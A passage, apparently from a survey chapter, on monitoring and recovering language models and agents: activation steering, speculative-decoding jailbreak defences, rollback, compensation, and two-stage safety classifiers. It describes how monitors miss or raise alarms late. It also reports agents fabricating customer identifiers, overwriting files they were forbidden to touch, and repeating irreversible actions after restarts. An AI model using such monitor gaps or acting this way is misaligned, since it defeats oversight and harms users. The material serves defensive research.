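BRT-Align treats a response as a path through the model's activations. The state $z_t$ is the activation vector at layer 20 for the latest token. Karnik and Bansal had the model always pick the most likely token, so they could treat each state as determining the next, $z_{t+1} = f(z_t)$. This is a simplification, because the next state also depends on the cache, which $z_t$ leaves out.

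For the margin, Karnik and Bansal used a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, which gives the probability $c$ that a text is offensive. The margin is

$$\ell(z_t) = 0.5 - c(y_0,\dots,y_t),$$

so the text counts as a failure when the classifier considers it at least 50% likely to be offensive. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that point to the end of the response, at token $T$. A small neural network learns to estimate it from the recursion

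$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(z_t),\, V(z_{t+1})\big\}, \qquad V(z_T) = \ell(z_T),$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose that the margin is 0.4 until an insult at the end lowers it to −0.2. One token before the insult, the value is $0.01 \times 0.4 + 0.99 \times (-0.2) = -0.194$. Repeating the calculation gives a negative value as far back as 40 tokens before the insult, so a network that learned the recursion perfectly could give a long warning.

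The steering rule follows the least restrictive filter. It adds a change $u_t$ to the activations:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(z_t) > \alpha,\\ \arg\max_{\|\epsilon\| \le R} V(z_t+\epsilon) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Above the threshold $\alpha$, the model continues normally. At or below it, the software samples random changes $\epsilon$ of length up to $R$ and uses the one with the highest predicted value.

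Karnik and Bansal trained a separate value network for each of five models, using prompts from BeaverTails, which covers many kinds of harm. On average, the first alarm came between tokens 7 and 12, depending on the model, and 7 to 10 tokens before the offensive text. A simpler version, which labelled every state with the margin at the end of the response, raised its first alarm later, between tokens 10 and 29.

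The earlier warnings came with more false alarms. On Llama 2 7B, the recursive version caught 98% of offensive responses but passed only 75% of inoffensive ones, compared with 96% and 84% for the simpler version. About 14% of this model's responses to BeaverTails prompts were offensive. At that rate, roughly three in five of the recursive version's alarms would be false.

The table shows how well steering worked on prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive responses. Coherence measures how similar the response is in meaning to the prompt. The last column gives the coherence for SAP, an earlier steering method that corrected only 12% to 40% of these responses.

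| Model | First alarm (token) | Responses made inoffensive | Coherence | Coherence with SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2 | 73% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Ministral 8B | 11.8 | 69% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.4 | 54% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 67% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The lower coherence is easy to see in some of the examples. In one, Llama 2 would have described a rape without steering, but the steered model generated a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

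The rule maximizes value rather than minimizing the change to the activations, although Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B, they allowed changes of length up to 100, while the longest activation vector at the steered layer had a length of 80, so steering could overwhelm what the model had computed.

Steering may also have made some harmless responses offensive. In a run on all the prompts, the share of offensive responses from gpt-oss-20b fell only from 1.9% to 1.7%. If steering had corrected 67% of the offensive responses and left the rest unchanged, the share would have fallen to about 0.6%.

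These results cover only offensive language. Polite, precise instructions for setting off an explosion would probably pass the monitor, because the tweet classifier would not rate them as offensive. As in the reset-token study, the same classifier shaped the training data and scored the final responses. A builder could replace this classifier with one for dangerous information, but sudden jumps in the score might make early warning harder.

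The value also predicts what will happen without intervention, not whether recovery is possible. Karnik and Bansal define it as the best result any intervention could achieve, but they compute it by assuming that the model continues on its own. They call a harmful response inevitable once this value falls to zero, yet their own steering often prevents one.

### SafeSpec

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, built recovery into speculative decoding, a technique for making large models faster. A small draft model writes ahead, and the large target model checks several tokens at once, which takes less time than writing them one by one. In SafeSpec, the draft model writes a whole segment, such as one step of reasoning, before each check:

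1. The target model reads the segment and rates its quality from 0 to 9. In the same pass, a small added network called the safety head reads the activations at the end of the segment and gives a safety score from 0 to 1.
2. If the safety score is below 0.4, the software deletes the segment and inserts a reflection prompt. This tells the model to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to refuse.
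3. The draft model then writes 20 alternative segments, and the software keeps the one with the highest safety score.
4. If the original segment is safe but its quality score is below 9, the target model rewrites it.

Xu and colleagues tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak and removed parts of it to see which mattered. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model.

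| Method | Successful attacks | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| 20 samples without reflection | 44% | 6% |
| Reflection with one sample | 27% | 8% |
| Reflection with 20 samples | 7% | 10% |
| Refusal at the first alarm | 1% | 73% |

Refusing at the first alarm stopped almost every attack, so the safety head was detecting them. Most of the full method's remaining failures must therefore have come from unsuccessful recovery.

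Xu and colleagues conclude from the 73% over-refusal rate that the safety head raises many false alarms, which recovery then corrects. But they also report an average of 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt, so at most 32% of the prompts could have set off an alarm. These figures are inconsistent, so the benefit of recovery for harmless requests is uncertain. Recovery still led to less over-refusal than a separate 0.6-billion-parameter guard model that refused after an alarm, which had a rate of 22%.

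Under attack, SafeSpec usually ends in a late refusal, like the reset-token models. A builder who wants a safe partial answer instead would have to change the reflection prompt.

### Why retries often fail together

Xu and colleagues use a simple probability argument for taking several samples. If each retry has a probability $p$ of being safe and the retries are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ retries is safe is

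$$P(K) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each retry is safe with probability $p = 0.4$, three retries all fail with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, so the chance of getting at least one safe response is 78%. With 20 retries, it is over 99.9%.

Real retries do worse than independent ones because they share the same model, the same prompt and usually the same beginning of the response. If these make harmful text very likely, then after one failed retry the next will probably fail too. Suppose a retry is safe 75% of the time for half of the prompts and 5% of the time for the other half. The average is still 40%, but extra retries help much less than if the chance were 40% for every prompt.

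| Retries | Every prompt has a 40% chance | Half have 75%, half have 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 56% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 82% |

Hu and colleagues found that plain retries, which deleted the hidden text and sampled again up to five times, reduced harmful responses only from 12.3% to 10.1%. With the same monitor, having the model criticise its mistake before continuing reduced them to 4.5%. Many of the failures that remained after plain retries could therefore be fixed, but only by retrying from a different context.

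Going back further also helped. When Hu and colleagues allowed more retries with a 20-token buffer, the share of harmful responses levelled off at about 4.5%. A single retry with a larger buffer lowered it to about 1% with a similar wait, which supports cutting the response back to well before the first harmful words.

If the software always picks the most likely token, a retry from the same point will repeat the deleted text. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a study of code generation, addresses this by making failed continuations less likely on the next attempt.

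More samples also give the monitor more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes 5% of harmful samples and all 20 samples are harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, assuming its errors are independent. SafeSpec's 44% attack success rate without reflection could therefore mean that safe samples were rare, that the safety head picked harmful ones, or both. Grading the chosen samples with a different monitor would help distinguish these explanations. If the retries run out, ending with a refusal is safer than showing the best of several bad samples.

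### Finding out which part has failed

A monitor is late if it raises its alarm after the harmful text has begun or when recovery no longer works. Builders can check for this by having people mark the first harmful sentence in a set of test responses, then comparing its position with that of the first alarm. Measuring the alarm's position from the start of the response is less informative. *PGuard* reports that 86% of the unsafe responses it detected were flagged within the first tenth of their length, but this figure excludes the responses it missed and doesn't show whether the alarms came before the harmful text.

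The builder can then start recovery manually at earlier points in the same responses. If recovery succeeds from those points but fails after the monitor's alarm, the monitor is raising the alarm too late. If recovery fails from every point, the recovery method needs improvement.

A loose threshold lets harmful responses through even though their scores have risen. The builder can save the monitor's scores and test different thresholds on them without generating new text. If a stricter threshold catches the missed responses and adds few false alarms, the original was too loose. If harmful and harmless responses have similar scores, no threshold will separate them well, and the monitor needs better training. The builder should count false alarms per response, since a low rate per check can add up to a high rate over a long answer.

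How long a score stays high is also informative. In *PGuard*'s tests, scores stayed above the threshold for at least 50 tokens in about 93% of flagged responses when the monitor kept a memory of earlier tokens, but in only 60% to 69% when it scored each token separately. If the score often jumps above the threshold for just one token, requiring several high scores in a row may remove false alarms, although it will delay real ones.

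Damage from steering is easiest to see in the steered responses alone, because an average over all traffic mostly reflects text the software never changed. BRT-Align lowered coherence on Llama 2 by only 0.01 when Karnik and Bansal averaged over all prompts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) checked for damage by measuring how unlikely the steered text was under the unsteered model, and how often sentences and four-word sequences repeated across a conversation. Steering every token caused a lot of repetition and the largest loss of general ability. Steering only the tokens that fell below a threshold did less harm.

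Standard benchmarks are not enough to measure how steering harms a model's answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that losses in coherence did not track losses in knowledge or fluency, so a model can keep its test scores while its answers stop making sense. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered responses scored 49 for coherence, while responses prompted to show the same behaviour scored about 88. Developers can also measure how a false alarm would affect users by turning steering on for harmless requests and having people compare the answers with the unsteered ones.

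## Recovery when an agent has already acted

If an agent sends a payment and the software then deletes that step from the agent's context, the money is still gone, and the agent no longer has a record of where it went. Recovery therefore has to address both the agent's context and the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, reports that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the systems involved. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

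### Which actions can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action $a$ as reversible if some other action $a^{-1}$ exactly restores the earlier state of the world:

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) = \text{id},$$

where id means no change. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can bring the world to an acceptable state. An irreversible action has no compensation, or only one with a prohibitive cost. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives everyday examples. Ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted is reversible. A mistaken notification is compensable because a second message can cancel it, although people may already have read the first. Deleting an account's archive is irreversible.

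In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turn this idea into five classes that software can assign to a tool call before running it, and they suggest a default policy for each class.

| Class | What recovery requires | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved state | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
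| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without approval |

Of the 536 tools rated, 333 change nothing. Of the other 203, 115 were rated irreversible and only 31 restorable. These ratings are drafts prepared with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the drafts and 67 were stricter, so the drafts may overstate how much an agent can undo.

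An action counts as restorable only if the software has a complete record of the earlier state, the agent has permission to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may meet the first condition, but it can't meet the other two.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common undo methods work. In all eight tests that included a later edit by a colleague, restoring a saved copy of the file erased that edit. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the starting state would have missed the loss.

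### A transfer in two steps

Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 with two tool calls, one that debits the user's account and one that credits the supplier's. The table shows the balances at each point where the agent could stop.

| Where the agent stops | User's account | Supplier's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | $500 | $0 | No payment |
| Between debit and credit | $0 | $0 | $500 missing and the bill unpaid |
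| After the credit | $0 | $500 | Payment complete |
| After the debit and a credit back to the user | $500 | $0 | No payment, perhaps with a fee |

The worst result in the table occurs when a monitor halts the agent between the call that debits the user's account and the call that pays the bill, even if the user authorised the debit and the tool worked correctly. Refusing at the start would have left the money in the account, and finishing would have paid the bill.

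Database engineers avoid this problem with transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or are all undone. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to agents. A run commits only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain invariants. Otherwise, the system rolls back its intermediate effects or compensates for them. In this example, the invariant is that the two accounts hold $500 in total.

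Once the debit has gone through, the agent can finish the payment or reverse it. Suppose the monitor reports a probability $p$ that the supplier's account is fraudulent, and a reversal costs $10. Finishing has an expected loss of $500p$ dollars, so reversing is cheaper if $p$ is above 2%. Both options need the credit tool, so the agent can do neither if the bank's service fails after the debit. The software should therefore check before the debit that the agent will still be able to finish or reverse the payment. A simpler solution is to give the agent a single transfer tool, so that the bank's software completes both the debit and the credit or neither.

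No single tool can undo an agent's actions when a task involves several companies. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then can't book a car. The usual remedy is a saga, a pattern that *POLAR* (2026) traces to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. A saga breaks a long task into small transactions and pairs each with an action that compensates for it, such as cancelling a booked flight.

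RAC applies this pattern to agents without changing the agents' own code:

1. The software logs every tool call, with its inputs and results.
2. If a call fails, the software retries it or looks for an alternative tool.
3. If that doesn't work, the software goes backwards through the log and runs the compensating action for each call. It takes the details it needs, such as a booking reference, from the log.
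4. It tells the agent what failed and what it has undone.

In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. *SagaLLM* (2025), which has a language model plan the compensations, succeeded in one. An ordinary agent never succeeded, even with a prompt that explained how to recover. With GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the methods, but the test shows that a stronger model won't necessarily undo its earlier actions when a later step fails.

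RAC also has a dangerous default. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so it could handle a sent email as if there were nothing to undo. Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown tools as irreversible, which is much safer.

Recovery can also take too many actions. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on their repaired version of SagaLLM, it got stuck replanning one task and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. Each compensation is itself an action in the world, so recovery needs a limit too.

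### ReGuard

A list of compensating actions isn't enough when the right recovery depends on the situation. For example, an agent with an over-budget shopping cart and only five removals left has to choose which items to remove. Pandya and colleagues' safeguard, ReGuard, learns such choices by trial and error in a simulator.

ReGuard uses one small model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, as both the monitor and the recovery policy. The model reads a text description $z$ of the situation and estimates $Q(z,a)$, the lowest safety margin the system would reach if the agent took action $a$ and then acted as safely as possible. Training fits the estimate to

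$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state after the action, $z'$ is its description, $\ell$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is a discount. BRT-Align uses a similar equation for chat responses, but it assumes that the model continues on its own. ReGuard assumes the best next action, so its value estimates whether the system can still be saved.

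If $Q$ is positive for the task policy's proposed action, ReGuard allows it. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest $Q$. Because the monitor and the recovery policy learn together, the monitor should raise the alarm while the recovery policy still has time to work. ReGuard doesn't need access to the task policy's weights, so Pandya and colleagues could train it once and use it with three models of different sizes.

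In their driving test, the agent read a text description of the car's position, heading and nearby obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. They first had each recovery policy drive the whole way. The privileged policy in the table learned by the same method as ReGuard but received the car's exact position instead of text.

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
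|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on action labels from the privileged policy | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the privileged policy. The policy trained on a language model's ratings did much worse, because the rating model couldn't reliably identify which actions would later lead to a crash. Before training a recovery policy on another model's ratings, developers should compare those ratings with real outcomes.

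ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its recovery policy. The monitor identified as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions from which the recovery policy could not have saved the car. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates what the recovery policy can do. It wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best possible policy could have recovered. A builder could make the monitor intervene earlier, and more often, by requiring $Q$ to exceed a positive threshold instead of zero.

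They then used ReGuard as a filter that took over only when its monitor reported danger. It had the highest success rate with all three models. The halting monitor from the same experiment barely improved its success rate, even when it used the 81.9% policy from the table for recovery. That policy could drive well when it was in control from the start, so the monitor probably raised its alarms too late.

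In another experiment, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by a language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. ReGuard had the correct steering action in its prompt, so this experiment tested only how well it persuaded the driver.

The shopping evidence is thin. The test used only eight starting carts, and ReGuard brought seven under budget. GPT-4o also brought seven under budget without special training, and the untrained version of ReGuard's own model did so for five. Pandya and colleagues note that ReGuard learns a single safety rule. If the user's budget depended on next month's rent, for example, the builder might have to retrain it.

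### Blocking an action and asking for another

Most agent builders don't have a simulator. A simpler design is a block-and-revise loop, in which a verifier checks each proposed action, blocks it if it breaks a rule and prompts the agent for another. The agent's own model then has to work out how to recover.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in 2,970 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop, using two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A plain agent ran its tool calls directly. Two other versions added a planner and a verifier, and in one of them the verifier's prompt also included the company's rules. A success was safe if the agent completed the task without breaking a rule, such as the requirement to check the customer's identity.

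| Model and task | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, general verifier | Safe successes, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of rule-breaking actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. They conclude that models can identify violations but can't find a safe alternative. The agents with verifiers also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although some of the increase came from the planner.

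The results don't fully support that conclusion. Safe success was also near zero without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the problem, and in the airline tasks the verifier made GLM-4-9B safer. The agents also did poorly without any interruption, succeeding in only 21.3% of those episodes. They succeeded in 18.7% of episodes where the verifier rejected something but the tools raised no errors, and in 7.7% of episodes with both a rejection and a tool error. These rates include unsafe successes, but they suggest that a rejection alone lowered success only slightly.

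The 94.1% figure also seems to leave out the most common violation. In the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B invented customer or order details in 93.7% of episodes. In one case, a customer didn't want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. Among the shop episodes with a verifier, the verifier or a tool error interrupted only half, so many invented details must have passed unnoticed. Sah and colleagues propose that software reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result, which wouldn't require a language model.

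Their loop also had a serious flaw. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the loop let the third one through anyway. This happened in 28 episodes, and the verifier gave the same reason each time, so more attempts probably wouldn't have helped. When Sah and colleagues counted these episodes as failures, the number of successes fell by only one. Letting rejected actions through therefore gained almost nothing in these tests, and in a real system it could send a payment that the verifier had just rejected.

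### What to return with a block

Recovery worked in one airline example where the verifier explained what was missing. The agent had tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity, and the verifier rejected the action and listed the acceptable forms of proof. The agent then asked for either a passport number or both an email address and postcode, and completed the task safely.

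*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such feedback. Its system records prompts, tool inputs and tool results as database rows, then checks which rows an action's details came from. For example, a user might ask an agent to buy the same shirt again, and an email the agent reads during checkout might contain an instruction to buy diet pills. A call to buy the pills looks normal on its own, but the system blocks it because the product number came from the email instead of the user's order history.

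They compared three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. All three reduced successful attacks to about zero, but they had very different effects on the user's task:

- Ending the run lowered task success by 36.2 percentage points compared with an undefended agent.
- Telling the agent only that it had violated a security policy lowered task success by 10.5 points.
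- Returning the failed rule, a specific explanation and the permitted data sources raised task success by 6.5 points, to 61%.

Because the policies blocked the same kinds of action in each case, the difference came from what happened after the block. However, hints may explain part of the improvement over the undefended agent. Another model wrote rules for each task, and the feedback could be as direct as an instruction to buy the shirt from the order history. A company's general rules would rarely point so clearly to the right answer. Some rules were also too strict and lowered the success of Kimi K2.5, a strong model, on another benchmark.

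A guard also has to recognise when an agent has found a safe alternative. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on sets of runs that start the same way. In each set, one run takes an unsafe action, a "Refuse" branch declines that action, and an "Aware" branch recognises the risk and completes the task another way. The guard therefore learns that an agent can encounter danger and still continue safely. Other examples use the same tools for harmless purposes, so the guard doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as dangerous.

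Across AgentDyn and a similar benchmark, AgentDojo, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while the agent's average task success fell by only 2.8 percentage points. It did less well on AgentHarm, which includes requests from malicious users. The score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test the guard without the Aware branches, so it is unknown how much those branches contribute. StepGuard only judges actions, so a builder still has to decide what the agent should do after an action is blocked.

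### Returning to a saved state

Feedback can't undo an action that has already gone through. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and files to that checkpoint, then adds the note to the context.

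In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and make a catalogue that included six deliberately damaged test files, which it was not allowed to change. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting and overwrote them. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs, and it still hadn't succeeded after 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to just before it ran the catalogue tool, kept its repairs and finished the task.

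Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, then removed parts of it to see which mattered.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context but not the files was worse than not rewinding at all. The agent's record of its work probably no longer matched the files. Without the note, the agent could repeat the mistake it had just undone.

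A more direct test of recovery used 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and retried each from the same point. Agents that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue. Agents that could rewind still failed most of the tasks, so rewinding doesn't remove the need to prevent mistakes.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give more attention to when to go back and what to remember. In their method, the agent can ask for a rollback, but a separate reviewer decides. The reviewer also checks the run every few steps, in case the agent hasn't noticed a problem. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the software looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

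The method then separates lasting knowledge from information about the agent's current state. Suppose an agent finds a key in a kitchen drawer, picks it up and later returns to a checkpoint from before it entered the kitchen. It should remember that the key is in the drawer, but not that it is holding the key. The memory therefore stores what the agent has learned about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's position and possessions, which come from the restored checkpoint.

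On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.75% of tasks with the full method, which combines rollback with keeping the lessons. It succeeded in 70.48% with the lessons alone and 69.37% with rollback alone. An ordinary agent succeeded in 67.89%, so most of the benefit came from combining the two. The full method used fewer than one rollback per task on average.

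These experiments measured task success, not harm prevented. In AgentRewind's tasks, the agent also received feedback on which requirement it had failed to meet. An agent that has deleted the wrong customer's record may get no such feedback, so a safety system would need a monitor to trigger the rewind.

Neither method can reverse effects outside the environment it controls. AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but can't undo network requests or calls to other services. If the agent sends an email and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, its restored context won't show that the email was sent, so the agent may send it again. *Always-On Agents* describes the same kind of failure, in which restarted agents repeat irreversible actions. The software should keep a log of external actions outside the checkpoints and give the log to the agent after every rewind.

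### A procedure for builders

These results suggest the following procedure for an agent that can change things outside its conversation:

1. Before deployment, classify each tool by what it can change, and treat unknown tools as irreversible. Replace risky tools with more reversible ones where possible, such as a tool that saves a draft instead of sending an email.
2. Before the agent starts a sequence of linked actions, check that it will be able to finish or reverse the sequence from every point along the way. If it won't, decline while declining is still safe.
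3. Before a reversible action, save the current state and confirm that the save worked.
4. Before a compensable action, identify the action that would compensate for it, and check its cost and the agent's permission to use it.
5. Before an irreversible action, check its details and where they came from. Schedule it after the steps most likely to fail, and ask a person to approve it if a mistake would be serious.
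6. After a block, return the rule, the reason and at least one permitted next step. If the agent repeats the same mistake, stop retrying and recover from the current state. Never let the action through because the retries have run out.
7. Before restoring a saved state, check whether anyone else has changed the same data. If they have, merge the changes or ask a person.

Asking for approval too often would make the agent tiresome to use. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of their policy to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and it would have required approval about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Saving files before changing them removed just one request, because almost none of the actions were edits to private files. Builders will therefore often need other ways to reduce approvals, such as spending limits that the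 user sets in advance.

The procedure would help in the earlier example, where an agent deleting old files from a shared folder finds the only copy of a company's accounts. The builder could give the agent a tool that moves files to a holding folder and records where they came from, but no tool for permanent deletion. When the agent tries to move the accounts, the check would block the call and return a message that no other copy exists, with a suggestion to leave that file and continue with the rest. A person could later approve permanent deletion of the moved files. If a colleague edits one of them in the meantime, the agent should put back the edited version, not the copy it saved.

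## Comparing helpfulness, delay and computing cost

Most requests to a chat service are harmless, so how much a safeguard disrupts everyday use depends heavily on its false alarms. A fair comparison runs both strategies on the same requests, with thresholds set to catch the same share of harmful responses. Otherwise, one strategy could look more helpful just because it misses more harmful responses.

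### A million harmless requests

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests. An early-refusal system with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% refuses 500 of them. A recovery system with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% restarts 5,000 responses. If 95% of those restarts end in a good answer, users lose only 250 answers.

If each restart discards 60 tokens, the recovery system wastes 300,000 tokens. The service generates 500 million tokens in total, at an average of 500 per answer, so the waste is 0.06% of its output.

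Let $a_E$ be the false-alarm rate of early refusal, $a_R$ the false-alarm rate of recovery, and $q$ the share of restarts that end well. Recovery loses fewer answers if

$$a_R(1-q) < a_E.$$

When $q$ is 95%, recovery can raise up to 20 times as many false alarms as early refusal without losing more answers. The table changes one assumption at a time. Early refusal loses 500 answers in every row.

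| Change to the example | Restarts | Answers lost with recovery | Tokens discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 250 | 300,000 |
| Only 80% of restarts end well | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| False alarms on 1% of requests | 10,000 | 500 | 600,000 |
| 0.5% chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent checks | 48,900 | 2,440 | 2.9 million |
| 400 tokens discarded per restart | 5,000 | 250 | 2 million |

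The 95% success rate may be optimistic. In the SafeSpec experiment, 73% of harmless XSTest questions ended in a refusal when the system refused at the first alarm, compared with 10% when it tried to recover. If 73% of the questions set off an alarm, about 86% of the recoveries succeeded. Another figure from the same experiment implies that at most 32% set off an alarm, in which case no more than about 69% of the recoveries succeeded. With 5,000 restarts, the first rate would lose roughly 700 answers and the second roughly 1,600. Either result would be worse than early refusal. But XSTest questions deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so restarts may succeed more often on ordinary requests.

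A restart also has a cost when it succeeds. If a lost answer costs the user $L$ and a restart costs $c$ in waiting and annoyance, recovery is better when

$$a_R\big[(1-q)L + c\big] < a_E L.$$

In the original example, recovery saves 250 answers but causes 5,000 restarts, or 20 restarts per answer saved. Recovery is worthwhile only if a restart bothers the user less than a twentieth as much as a lost answer. That is probably true when a restart adds a second of waiting, but may not be when it erases half a page that the user was reading.

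The monitor can use far more computation than generating the discarded text because it runs on every request. If it adds 1% to total computation, that equals about 5 million tokens, 17 times the waste from restarts. The training-free version of Any-Depth Alignment can add up to 20%, or 100 million tokens. A builder who wants to save computation should therefore first reduce the monitor's overhead.

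### A two-stage monitor in production

The 0.05% false-alarm rate in the example is close to what a commercial system has achieved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's monitor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic conversations that it generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow. The 2025 version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

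The new system works in two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the main model's activations throughout the exchange and gives it a score.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier reads the response together with the prompt.
3. The software combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to block.

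Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. If the probe had made the final decision at the same threshold, it would have refused everything it escalated.

A false alarm from the first-stage probe only triggers a second check, so the designers can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most attacks. The second-stage classifier can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because attacks that get past the probe never reach the classifier.

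The same design saves computation. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first escalates a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

An earlier cascade used a small language model as its first stage. That model used about a third as much compute as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used on average $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times the compute of running the second stage on everything. A probe as the first stage uses almost no compute, so with 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and Anthropic puts the total overhead at roughly 1%.

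Training also averages the probe's score over 16 tokens, which makes it harder for an isolated word to set off an alarm. The training loss gives most weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless beginning of a response that later becomes dangerous, but a high score on a harmless response brings a large penalty.

The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues built. The last two columns come from attacks by people Anthropic paid to look for weaknesses.

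| Design | Relative computing overhead | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

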